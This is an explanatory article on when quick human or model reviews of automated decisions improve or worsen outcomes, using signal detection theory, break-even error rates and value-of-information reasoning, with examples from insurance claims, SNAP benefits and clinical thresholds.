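# When a Quick Review of an Automated Decision Helps, Adds Nothing or Does Harm

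## What does it mean to treat a review as a test?

Software now makes many routine decisions about claims, benefits and payments, and organisations often have someone look at each decision briefly before it takes effect. Sometimes the law requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*).

Suppose a system decides 1,000 insurance claims a day. Its decision on each claim, which takes effect unless someone steps in, is the *automated output*. A clerk looks at the outputs one after another, spending a few seconds on each. Each look is a *quick review*. It is far too short to decide the claim afresh, but it may be long enough to notice a bill for the wrong patient.

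Real reviews can be even shorter. Citing internal documents, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims where the test or procedure did not match the diagnosis. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

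The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to an automated decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. To find out when a review does improve them, we can treat it as a doctor treats a blood test. The test comes back positive for some healthy people and negative for some sick ones, and a doctor who knows how often each mistake happens can judge whether the test is worth ordering. A quick review also has two possible results, a *flag* (the reviewer objects) and a *pass* (the reviewer lets the output stand), and either can be wrong.

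### The four outcomes

Say that 100 of the day's 1,000 outputs are wrong. The clerk flags 44 of those 100, and also flags 90 of the 900 that are right. If every flag reverses the decision, the day looks like this:

| | Output is wrong (100) | Output is right (900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer flags** | Wrong output caught: 44 | Right output overturned: 90 |
| **Reviewer passes** | Wrong output missed: 56 | Right output passed: 810 |

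The figure of 100 wrong outputs is hypothetical. The clerk's two rates come from *EduPanel* (2026), a study in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A clerk with a few seconds per claim may do better or worse.

Three of the symbols are probabilities that anyone can read off the table:

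- **e**, the error rate, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review: 100 in 1,000, or 10%.
- **h**, the catch rate, is the probability that the reviewer flags an output that is wrong: 44%.
- **f**, the false-alarm rate, is the probability that the reviewer flags an output that is right: 10%.

People often confuse f, the share of right outputs that get flagged, with the share of flags that are mistaken. The clerk raises 134 flags and 90 of them are mistaken, about two thirds, even though f is only 10%. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so flagging even a small fraction of them can produce more mistaken flags than correct ones.

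Each rate is also an average over a particular set of cases. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so h depends on the size of the errors. The rate e covers only the outputs that reach the reviewer. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors received denials, so the relevant e would be the share of denials that were wrong, and even careful doctors could not have caught a claim that the insurer had wrongly paid.

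One of those denials shows how a case in the lower left cell of the table looks from outside. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. One Cigna doctor signed the denial and another upheld it on appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test medically necessary. Calling the original output "wrong" means treating the outside reviewer's slower examination as the standard, and every estimate of e, h or f needs a standard of this kind.

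A reviewer can catch an error and still fail to correct it. The repair rate, **r**, is the probability that a flagged wrong output is replaced with a right one. When a claim can only be paid or denied, r is 1, because ruling out the wrong answer leaves only the right one. A benefit amount can be wrong in many ways, so a clerk may see that $310 is too high and enter $280 when the household should get $240.

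The remaining symbols measure value. **L** is the gain from correcting a wrong output, and **M** is the loss from overturning a right one. Each is the difference between two results. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had students play quality inspectors in a factory. A student won 1 point for rejecting a defective item and lost 2 for accepting it; accepting an intact item won 1 point and rejecting it lost 1. Suppose the automated output is "accept". If the item is defective, reversing the output turns −2 into +1, so L is 3. If the item is intact, reversing it turns +1 into −1, so M is 2. For an output of "reject", L is 2 and M is 3. L and M therefore depend on the type of output, and a system that both pays and denies claims may need a separate pair for each decision.

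They also depend on whose gains and losses count. For van Terheyden, a corrected denial was worth $350 and some months of letters, but in the insurer's accounts it was a $350 expense.

Finally, **c** is the cost of one review, mostly the reviewer's time. At five seconds each, our clerk reviews the day's 1,000 claims in about 83 minutes. A fuller review costs much more. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed Cigna's system, told ProPublica that some claims cost more to review than to pay.

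To compare a day with the clerk to a day without, we need a single figure for each. The *expected value* of a way of deciding is its average result over many cases. We calculate it by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a free ticket that pays $10 one time in five and nothing otherwise has an expected value of $2.

Whether 44 good reversals make up for 90 bad ones depends on L and M. For a given reviewer, overrides do more good than harm when the automated system's error rate is above a certain level, called the *break-even error rate*.

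### Seeing better and being more suspicious

A high catch rate proves little by itself, because a clerk who flags every claim catches every error without having to read the claims. *Signal detection theory*, a set of tools for describing how well an observer can tell a signal from noise, addresses this by splitting performance into two parts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI, with the system's errors as the signal.

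The clerk's impression of each output can be placed on a horizontal line that runs from "looks fine" on the left to "looks badly off" on the right. Impressions of correct outputs form a bell curve toward the left, and impressions of wrong outputs form a second bell curve of the same shape further to the right. The curves overlap because some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look normal. Knowingly or not, the clerk sets a cutoff on the line and flags every output that falls to its right. The share of the "wrong" curve beyond the cutoff is h, and the share of the "correct" curve beyond it is f.

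*Sensitivity*, written d' and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The *criterion* is the position of the cutoff, which sets how much evidence of error the reviewer needs before flagging an output. When d' is 0, the curves coincide and the flags carry no information. With the cutoff midway between the peaks, a reviewer with a d' of 1 catches 69% of wrong outputs and falsely flags 31% of right ones. With a d' of 2.3, the rates are 87% and 13%. Douer and Meyer calculate these rates for the two warning systems in their experiment.

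Going from observed rates back to d' takes one formula, which Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, set out:

d' = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a probability into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and lower probabilities give negative numbers. For our clerk, z(44%) is about −0.15 and z(10%) is about −1.28, so d' is about 1.13. (Benk and Miller write the criterion as c, but we already use c for the cost of a review, so we write out "criterion".) The calculation assumes two bell curves of equal width. If real impressions don't fit that assumption, a d' from a single pair of rates is only an approximation.

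Suppose a manager complains about missed errors, and the next month the clerk catches 71 wrong outputs a day instead of 44. This could have happened in two quite different ways.

The clerk may have become more suspicious. If d' stays at 1.13 and the cutoff moves left to the midpoint between the peaks, the catch rate rises to 71%, but the clerk also overturns roughly 260 right outputs a day, up from 90. Or the clerk may have become better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, perhaps because a new screen shows the diagnosis beside the bill. If false alarms stay at 90 while catches rise to 71, d' has risen to about 1.8. A manager who counts only the errors caught would see the same improvement in both cases.

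Reviewers can also be programs, and some of the clearest evidence of growing suspicion comes from them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations that either were right or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. The models could always see the customer comment that exposed the breach. The researchers varied the accompanying account of how an assistant had supposedly reached the recommendation, from no account at all to a long one in which the assistant claimed to have verified the requirements.

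The longer accounts led reviewers to flag more recommendations, not fewer. When the comments carried no label to show which restaurant they described, the false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. The catch rate was already 99% and rose only to 100%. Sensitivity (d') was 2.42 with no account and 2.66 with the detailed one, while overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, so the extra flags came from a shift in the reviewers' criterion. The exact d' values are unreliable because the catch rates are so close to 100%, but the rise in false alarms is clear. Its size varied widely between models. One went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96% with the most elaborate account, while the rates for two Anthropic models changed by 8 and 11 points.

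A program's catch rate, like a person's, is not fixed. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements, one line per lookup. It caught none of the planted defects with no lookups, 32% with one and all of them with nine. Any value of h therefore depends on both the reviewer and what the reviewer has the time and means to inspect.

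### Three jobs called review

Gaube and colleagues list several things an overseer can do after finding a problem, including correcting the output, flagging the case and escalating the decision. Organisations tend to call all of these "review". But the consequences of the same h and f depend on what happens after the reviewer objects, so it helps to distinguish three arrangements.

In a **veto with replacement**, or *override*, the clerk's own decision replaces the automated one whenever the clerk objects. The table above describes this arrangement. A false alarm causes the full loss M, because nobody checks again before the correct output is replaced.

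In a **screen**, a flag starts a slower and fuller examination, a step known as *escalation*. A false alarm takes up the time of that examination, and incurs M only if the examination also goes wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a screen for SNAP, the American programme that helps low-income households buy food. Caseworkers make the initial decision rather than an automated system, but the structure carries over. In one version, a language model reads each file and flags possible discrepancies. An experienced reviewer then spends five minutes on each flag, and confirmed errors go back to the caseworker for correction.

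Chohlas-Wood assumes that the model flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and that 80% of the real errors it flags are corrected. In the symbols above, h and r are both 0.8 for visible errors, so the process repairs 64% of them. These are assumptions for a simulation, since the flagging tool is so far hypothetical. Chohlas-Wood also assumes that 80% of flags point to actual errors, but this is a share of the flags, so it does not mean that f is 20%.

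A screen cannot correct the errors it passes. Insurers' handling of requests to approve treatment in advance is an example. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners says that software approves the straightforward requests and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Her company manages billing for hospitals and doctors, so it has an interest in the matter. By her account, the software determines which patients face a possible denial, even though insurers can truthfully say that it denies nothing. She also says that physicians no longer check a random sample of the automatic approvals.

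**A fresh decision with the output in view.** The reviewer decides the case with the system's answer on the screen. The reviewer doesn't flag disagreement separately; an override is a final decision that differs from the output. Douer and Meyer's inspectors worked this way. Each saw a rectangle whose length hinted at a defect, next to a red or green signal from an automatic classifier, and then accepted or rejected the item.

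Seeing the answer first can change the standard people apply. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a given theme ran through a set of 16 words, and showed some of them recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw recommendations required less evidence to declare a theme present than those who worked without the AI, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d'. The criterion measured here was for declaring a theme present, not for judging the AI wrong, so the result doesn't show whether people became more willing to object to the AI's answer.

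h and f are also hardest to interpret in this arrangement. When the final decision matches the output, the reviewer may have worked through the case and reached the same answer, or may have copied the output, and nobody can tell which from the decision alone.

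## When does acting on a quick review help, add nothing or do harm?

The clerk reverses 44 wrong decisions and 90 right ones, which leaves 854 right decisions out of 1,000. The system alone would have made 900. The reviews lower accuracy even though the clerk tells wrong outputs from right ones much better than chance.

The same subtraction works for any reviewer whose flags all become overrides. Accuracy gains the wrong outputs that the reviewer flags and repairs, a share e·h·r of the total, and loses the right outputs that the reviewer flags, a share (1 − e)·f:

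change in accuracy = e·h·r − (1 − e)·f

The formula does not include errors that the reviewer misses, because they would have taken effect without the review too. It also excludes wrong outputs that the reviewer replaces with other wrong ones, as long as the replacements do no more damage.

### One reviewer behind different systems

Suppose a sharper reviewer replaces the clerk, with h = 0.6 and f = 0.05, which gives a d' of about 1.9, compared with the clerk's 1.13. Each case has only two possible answers, so r = 1. The table shows the effect of this reviewer on 1,000 outputs from systems of different quality.

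| Error rate of the system | Wrong outputs fixed | Right outputs broken | Accuracy without review | Accuracy with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 49 | 98% | 94.3% |
| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 95% | 93.25% |
| 7.7% | 46 | 46 | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 90% | 91.5% |
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 80% | 88% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but the system makes more errors further down the table. The large majority of outputs are right in every row, so the number of right outputs the reviewer breaks hardly changes, while the number of wrong ones the reviewer fixes grows tenfold. Setting the change in accuracy to zero gives a break-even error rate of f/(h·r + f), which is 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%. Overrides raise accuracy when the system's error rate is above 7.7% and lower it when the rate is below.

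This reviewer overturns one right output in 20, so accuracy with review can never exceed 95%, however good the system becomes. Suppose engineers halve the system's error rate from 10% to 5%. Accuracy then rises by five points without review but by only 1.75 points with it, because overrides that used to add 1.5 points now subtract 1.75. Reviews that an organisation had good reason to set up for an early version of a system can therefore make a later version's results less accurate.

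### Putting a value on each mistake

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. To allow for stakes, we multiply corrections by L and wrongful overrides by M, and then subtract the cost of the review, c:

net value per case = e·h·r·L − (1 − e)·f·M − c

The organisation pays c on every case, flagged or not. Setting the net value to zero and solving for e gives the general break-even error rate:

break-even error rate = (f·M + c) / (h·r·L + f·M)

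The numerator is the average loss per case from reviewing a system that makes no errors, which comes from false alarms and the reviewer's time. The denominator is how much more a review is worth when the output is wrong than when it is right, because a wrong output adds a chance h·r of gaining L and removes a chance f of losing M.

A lower repair rate raises the break-even rate. If our reviewer spots wrong benefit amounts as before but enters the right amount for only half of those spotted, r is 0.5 and the break-even rate rises from 7.7% to 14.3%.

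Stakes can move the break-even rate much further. In Douer and Meyer's inspection task, L was 3 and M was 2 for an "accept", while L was 2 and M was 3 for a "reject". With our reviewer's rates and time not counted, the break-even rate is 5.3% for "accept" and 11.1% for "reject". If the classifier were wrong 8% of the time on both, the reviewer should override acceptances that look wrong but let all rejections stand.

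When errors are rare but costly, review can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy. Suppose a payment system sends one payment in 200 to the wrong account. In 1,000 payments, our reviewer stops 3 of the 5 misdirected ones but also blocks about 50 good ones, so accuracy falls from 99.5% to 94.8%. If stopping a misdirected payment saves $2,000 (L) and blocking a good one costs $20 (M) in phone calls and delay, the reviews save $6,000 and cost about $1,000, so they are clearly worth having. With L at 100 times M, the break-even error rate is 0.083%, or about one payment in 1,200. As a rule of thumb, when reviewers' time costs little, an organisation can overturn up to L/M right outputs for every wrong one it corrects without losing money.

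L can also be smaller than M. If wrongly approving a small claim costs an insurer $20, and wrongly refusing one leaves a patient $100 worse off, then L is a fifth of M for approvals. Overriding approvals then does harm on balance unless more than 29% of them are wrong. This calculation includes the patient's loss, and an insurer that counts only its own money would reach a different answer.

The reviewer's time is often the least important factor. At a wage of $25 an hour, five seconds cost about 3.5 cents. If L and M are both $350, the size of the blood-test bill in the Cigna case, and the system is wrong 5% of the time, false alarms cost an average of $16.60 per claim, so counting only wages would miss almost the whole cost of the review. The reviewer's time can rule out a review when correcting an error is worth very little. Once c reaches h·r·L, the break-even rate reaches 100%, and even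 a system that is always wrong wouldn't justify the review. At 3.5 cents per review, that happens when correcting an error is worth less than about six cents.

### When a flag is too weak to act on

At a 5% error rate, acting on our reviewer's flags does harm because a flagged output, though much more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one, is still probably right. Before the review, the odds of error are 1 to 19. The reviewer flags 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, so a flag multiplies those odds by 12. They become 12 to 19, which is a 39% probability of error. A flag would have to multiply the odds by 19 to make an error as likely as not.

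At a 20% error rate, the odds of error start at 1 to 4. The same flag raises them to 12 to 4, or a 75% chance of error, so overriding makes sense. When the stakes are unequal, overriding makes sense only if the odds of error after a flag exceed M/(r·L). A payment flagged by the payment reviewer has only a 6% chance of being misdirected, but that is more than enough to justify overriding when L is 100 times M.

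In decision theory, a signal's *value of information* is how much the best possible use of the signal raises the expected value of the decision. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the idea in 1966 by asking what a construction company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid before making its own. The answer is the expected profit from its best bid with that knowledge, minus the expected profit from its best bid without it.

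Defined this way, the value of free information cannot be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the signal and do what they would have done without it (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*).

The result has an older and more general form in the statistician David Blackwell's work. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one source of information more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any pattern of expected losses achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. A review is at least as informative as no review, since a manager can ignore the flags and decide as if there had been no review.

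However, the value can easily be zero. Weber (2009), in *Simple methods for evaluating and comparing binary experiments*, considers a signal with two possible results and a choice between two actions. The signal is worth nothing if the same action is best after either result. For a reviewer with equal stakes and r = 1, by Weber's condition, the review has value only if the odds against error lie between (1 − h)/(1 − f), which measures the strength of a pass, and h/f, which measures the strength of a flag. For our reviewer, these limits are 0.42 and 12. At a 20% error rate, the odds against error are 4, which is inside the range. At 5%, they are 19, which is outside it, so the best policy is to let all outputs stand, flagged or not.

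Harm therefore comes from how people use the flag. Amin and colleagues prove a version of this for a person who receives advice from an AI system. Under squared error and a family of similar loss measures, the effect of the advice equals its value when used optimally, minus a penalty for how far the person's decisions are from the optimal ones. In a review, the person instead supplies the signal about the machine, but the same calculation applies. At a 5% error rate, even the best use of the flags adds no right decisions, so the 17.5 per 1,000 lost by overriding on them are all due to misuse. At 20%, the best use of the flags adds 80 right decisions per 1,000, and a manager who refused to let the reviewer override would lose all 80.

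The conclusion that the review is worth nothing applies only to the actions available here. A flagged output with a 39% chance of being wrong may well deserve a fuller examination, and flags too weak to justify an override can still be useful if the reviewer can escalate them. Escalation is discussed later, with limited reviewer time.

Weak flags can also become useful when combined. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with two sources that each catch 70% of cases and have a 1% false-positive rate. If the sources make their mistakes independently, the chance of disease is only 6.5% after one positive result but 83.1% after two. On the same assumption, two copies of our reviewer could improve the 5% system if an override required both to flag the output. They would fix 18 outputs per 1,000 and break about 2.4, raising accuracy from 95% to about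 96.6%. But two reviewers who look at the same screen are unlikely to make independent mistakes, and so are a reviewer and a system that rely on the same evidence.

### Choosing between two reviewers

Blackwell's definition also ranks reviewers against each other. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when a case has only two possible states, such as right and wrong, the ranking can be stated in terms of the two kinds of mistake, here missed errors and false alarms. A reviewer who misses fewer errors (a higher h) and raises fewer false alarms (a lower f) than a colleague is at least as useful for every decision, whatever the stakes.

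Choosing between two reviewers is harder when one catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Weber compares two medical tests with this trade-off. One catches 70% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 45%, and the other catches 60% with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Weber concludes that neither is better for all decisions.

That conclusion looks mistaken. Someone using the second test could treat a random quarter of its negative results as positive. This would raise its catch rate to 70%, the same as the first test's, and its false-alarm rate to 40%, which is still lower than the first test's. Because the second test beats the first even when deliberately degraded in this way, it must be at least as good in every use. The same is true of reviewers with these rates, so a manager who hired on catch rate alone would pick the wrong reviewer.

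### The same rule in medicine

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order a test and let the result decide. They derived two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower one, the *testing threshold*, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one, the *test-treatment threshold*. The test is worth doing only between the two, where its result can change what happens to the patient. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is and on the benefits and risks of treatment.

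Here, "disease" corresponds to "the output is wrong", "treatment" to "override" and "test" to "quick review". The testing threshold is then the break-even error rate, which is 7.7% for our reviewer at equal stakes, not counting the time the review takes.

A quick review also adds nothing when a system is wrong so often that even the outputs the reviewer passes are more likely wrong than right. If there are only two possible answers, the best policy is then to reverse every output without looking. For our reviewer, this upper threshold is an error rate of 70.4%. Few organisations would run a system that bad, but a good average can hide groups of cases above the threshold. A system that is right 95% of the time overall might be wrong about nearly every claim with a particular billing code. Once someone has found the pattern, the organisation should reverse all of those decisions without a quick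 review or, better, fix the rule.

A cost per review narrows the useful range from both ends, as a risky test does in medicine. In *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, Felder and Mayrhofer (2017) extended the threshold to treatments that sometimes fail, much as our repair rate r allows for corrections that sometimes fail.

### A recent rule for financial documents

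A rule for reviewing automated readings of invoices and bank statements looks simpler than ours. Software that reads such documents can drop a minus sign or turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00, and a person may check doubtful figures before anyone acts on them. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, asks when that check is worth its cost. Let q be the probability that a figure is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and r_H the probability that the figure is still wrong after the review. (Despite the notation, r_H is an error rate and has nothing to do with our repair rate r.) Accepting the figure at once has an expected loss of (1 − q)·L. Reviewing it has an expected loss of c + r_H·L. Review is therefore better if and only if:

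q < 1 − r_H − c/L

Since 1 − q is our error rate e, the condition becomes e > r_H + c/L. Review has to lower the error rate by enough to pay for the reviewer's time. Lonkar concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field on a form, because errors in different fields have different consequences. An error in an account number can cost far more than one in a product description.

The condition treats r_H as a given number that doesn't change with q. This is reasonable if the reviewer ignores the software's reading and types the figure in afresh from the scanned page, because the errors that remain are then the reviewer's own. A quick review works differently. It leaves behind the system's errors that the reviewer missed or failed to repair, plus the errors that the reviewer introduced:

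error rate after review = e·(1 − h·r) + (1 − e)·f

For our reviewer, this is 6.75% when reviewing the 5% system and 12% when reviewing the 20% system. If we substitute the formula for r_H and assume, as Lonkar does, that every error is equally serious, the condition becomes ours. The two rules agree as long as the organisation measures r_H on the system it is deciding about.

Using an error rate measured after review on one system to decide whether to review another can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose an organisation finds that review leaves 12% of outputs wrong on a system that is wrong 20% of the time, then installs one that is wrong 10% of the time. Because 10% is below 12%, it seems that review would no longer help, but the same reviewer would reduce the new system's error rate to 8.5%. The opposite mistake is just as easy. If review leaves 6.75% of outputs wrong on a system that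 is wrong 5% of the time, it seems worthwhile for a system that is wrong 7% of the time, but it would raise that system's error rate to 7.45%.

Lonkar notes that a practical model may need to allow for errors introduced during review, correlated errors, queueing delays and differences in reviewers' skill. He also asks organisations to report how often reviewers accept the machine's errors (1 − h) and how often they "correct" outputs that were right (f). These are the rates needed to work out r_H for a new system. The paper is purely theoretical and contains no measurements of either rate.

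### Where the formulas can mislead

So far h and f have stayed fixed while e varied. That suits a test that gives only a yes or no, but a reviewer can move their cutoff. Mungan raises this objection to Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*. Many medical tests return a number on a scale, and the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. An analyst who fixes the cutoff in advance therefore underestimates the range in which testing is worthwhile.

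In the 5% example, the same correction raises the cutoff until a borderline impression is 19 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. With the reviewer's d' still at 1.9 and assuming the two equal bell curves from the previous section, the catch rate drops from 60% to 27% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.6%. In 1,000 outputs the reviewer now fixes about 14 and breaks about 6, so accuracy rises from 95% to 95.8%. The reviewer could tell right outputs from wrong ones well enough to improve this system, but objected too readily.

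At a 1% error rate, even the best cutoff yields only one extra right decision in about 3,000 reviews, and a small c can cancel that. This gain also depends on real impressions following the theory at the far ends of the bell curves, which they may not, and on the reviewer keeping to a very strict cutoff for hours. If a reviewer who rarely sees an error stops looking carefully, h falls as the system improves, with no gain in discrimination to make up for it.

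The formulas also use one L and one M for all cases. If stakes vary, a gain calculated from averages is right only when the reviewer catches cheap and expensive errors at the same rate. Suppose 45 of 50 wrong outputs would cost $10 each and the other 5 would cost $1,000 each. The average cost is $109, so the formula values catching 30 of them at $3,270. The true gain is $300 if all 30 are cheap, and $5,250 if they include all five expensive ones. The experts in *EduPanel* caught large planted errors more often than small ones, so the true gain would tend towards the higher figure where large errors are also the costly ones. But a small error can be costly too, such as a single wrong digit in an account number. An organisation that knows its stakes vary should add up the value of the errors its reviewers catch instead of multiplying two averages.

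The break-even rule compares e with a threshold, but e is usually uncertain. For a single choice between overriding and not overriding, this uncertainty does little harm. The net value rises in a straight line with e, so we can use the average of the plausible values. If the system is equally likely to be wrong 5% or 20% of the time, the average is 12.5%, and letting our reviewer override gains 31 right decisions per 1,000 on average. An organisation that knew which rate applied would allow overrides only in the 20% case and would gain 40 per 1,000 on average. An audit that established the rate would therefore add about nine right decisions per 1,000, on average, from then on.

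The lower the break-even rate, the more outputs such an audit has to check. Lonkar gives the formula for the most favourable case, in which an auditor checks a random sample and finds no errors. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below our reviewer's 7.7%, the auditor needs 38 correct outputs in a row. For the payment system, with its break-even rate of 0.083%, the auditor needs about 3,600. Both numbers assume that cases are independent. Lonkar warns that some are not, such as invoices from a single supplier's template, and that these can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Where errors are rare and very costly, an organisation may therefore have to decide whether to act on its reviewers' flags without knowing whether its error rate is above or below the break-even rate.

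## What if the reviewer relies on the same evidence as the system?

An audit can establish how often a system is wrong, but the break-even calculation also requires the catch rate. The catch rate depends on which outputs the system gets wrong, so a reviewer's general accuracy isn't enough to determine it.

Suppose a system decides whether to pay or deny 1,000 claims and gets 950 right. Three clerks each check its decisions by deciding every claim themselves and flagging the ones they disagree with. Each clerk also gets 950 right, and the clerks differ only in which 50 claims they get wrong.

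| The clerk's mistakes | Flags raised | System errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same claims as the system's | 0 | 0 |
| Half on the same claims | 50 | 25 |
| Unrelated to the system's | 95 | 47.5 |

Removing the first clerk would not change any decisions. Half of the other two clerks' flags are correct, so overriding the system on every flag gains nothing if a wrong override does as much harm as a correct one does good. But if the organisation escalates the flags and a fuller examination settles each one correctly, the second clerk's flags lead to 25 corrections and the third clerk's to about 47.

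The clerks differ in the *marginal value* of their information, which is how much the best use of two sources together improves on the best use of one of them alone. Amin and colleagues define it for AI advice given to a person, and prove that it can be any multiple, from zero upwards, of the value the advice has by itself. For a review, we swap the roles and measure what the reviewer's flags add once the output is known. The earlier formulas already do this, because they compare overriding the output with letting it stand, but they are correct only if h and f describe this reviewer on this system's outputs.

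The third clerk's mistakes are *conditionally independent* of the system's. Once we know the right answer to a claim, knowing the system's answer doesn't help us predict the clerk's. The clerk gets wrong 5% of the claims the system got right and 5% of those it got wrong. This independence is hard to achieve when the clerk and the system read the same form.

### Cases that are hard for both

Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer flags 2% of its correct outputs. Of the system's errors, 80% are hard cases in which the file points to the wrong answer, perhaps because a clinic entered the wrong diagnosis. Because the reviewer reads the same file, they flag only 10% of these. The other 20% are easy cases, such as a bill for the wrong patient, and the reviewer flags 90% of them. Overall, the reviewer catches 26% of the system's errors (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

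The organisation doesn't know this. It tested the reviewer on errors its staff had planted, and 80% of those were easy, so the reviewer scored 74%.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Expected from the test | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs fixed (of 50) | 37 | 13 |
| Right outputs broken (of 950) | 19 | 19 |
| Net change in right decisions | +18 | −6 |

The reviewer works just as well on the job as in the test, but meets a different mix of errors. The system's 5% error rate is above the break-even rate estimated from the test (2.6%) but below the real break-even rate (7.1%).

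The mix of errors can also change when the system improves. If engineers remove all the easy errors, the error rate falls to 4% and the catch rate to 10%. The reviewer then fixes 4 outputs per 1,000 and wrongly changes about 19 correct ones.

Most of the errors a good system makes may well be hard to spot, since it already handles the claims that are clear from the file. But a reviewer may still catch some easily. If software reads 1,250.00 on an invoice as 12,500.00, a person looking at the same invoice may notice at once. A reviewer with the same evidence repeats the system's mistake only if both misread the evidence in the same way, or if the evidence is wrong or incomplete.

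### Less accurate but still informative

A reviewer who is less accurate than a system can also add something. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 emergency patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to admit each patient or send them home. The researchers compared these decisions with a standard risk score, calculated from nine items such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin.

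Patients counted as needing admission if they went on to need urgent treatment, died within 30 days or returned to hospital after discharge. A decision was correct if the doctor admitted one of these patients or sent home anyone else. The doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time, and a cutoff of 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But the doctors were deliberately cautious and admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need it, while the cutoff of 7 would have missed 27% of them.

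Alur and colleagues tested whether the doctors had information that the score lacked. They paired patients who were identical on all nine items and swapped the doctors' decisions for the two patients in each pair. If doctors know nothing relevant beyond those items, a swap should improve the decisions as often as it worsens them. In 1,000 identical pairs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse, 2 made them better, and the rest made no difference. The doctors were telling apart patients whom no algorithm could distinguish using those nine items alone.

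The same test works for a reviewer if we pair cases on the system's output instead of its inputs. It shows whether the reviewer adds information, but not whether that information is enough to justify an override. It can also mislead when the decision affects the outcome. Alur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though in the hospitals they studied, a specialist rather than the emergency doctor usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. Unlike a quick reviewer, the emergency doctors had examined their patients in person.

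### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a clerk reads a diagnosis on a form, sees that the system reached the same conclusion, and becomes more confident. If the system used the same form, the clerk still has only one piece of evidence. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called *correlation neglect*.

Amin and colleagues model this situation mathematically. A person has to estimate a quantity, and the loss is the squared error. There are many small, independent cues about the quantity, and the AI and the person each average the cues they have. The *overlap coefficient*, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI uses 100 cues and the person has 60 of them, λ is 0.6.

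Overlap reduces the informational gain from the AI's advice, because less of the advice is new. For someone who allows for the overlap, the advice can still do no harm. A person with correlation neglect also pays a behavioural penalty for counting the shared cues twice. Their expected error is:

expected squared error = 1/T + 2·λ·τ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

Each τ measures the strength of one source of evidence, as one divided by its variance: τ_0 for what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H for the human's cues and τ_A for the AI's. The first term is the error the person would have if the sources really were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. The expected error is 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ_0 + τ_A) for the AI alone.

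Which of the three does best depends on the overlap and on how strong the AI is. The boundaries in this table apply when τ_0 and τ_H are equal:

| Overlap (λ) | Best arrangement as the AI gets stronger |
|---|---|
| Low: below 0.5 | Person with advice, then AI alone |
| Middle: 0.5 to 0.75 | Person alone, then person with advice, then AI alone |
| High: above 0.75 | Person alone, then AI alone |

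At middle overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse because its advice mostly repeats evidence the person already has. At high overlap, the person with advice never does best. In all three rows, a strong enough AI working alone does best, as long as people don't get better at using its advice.

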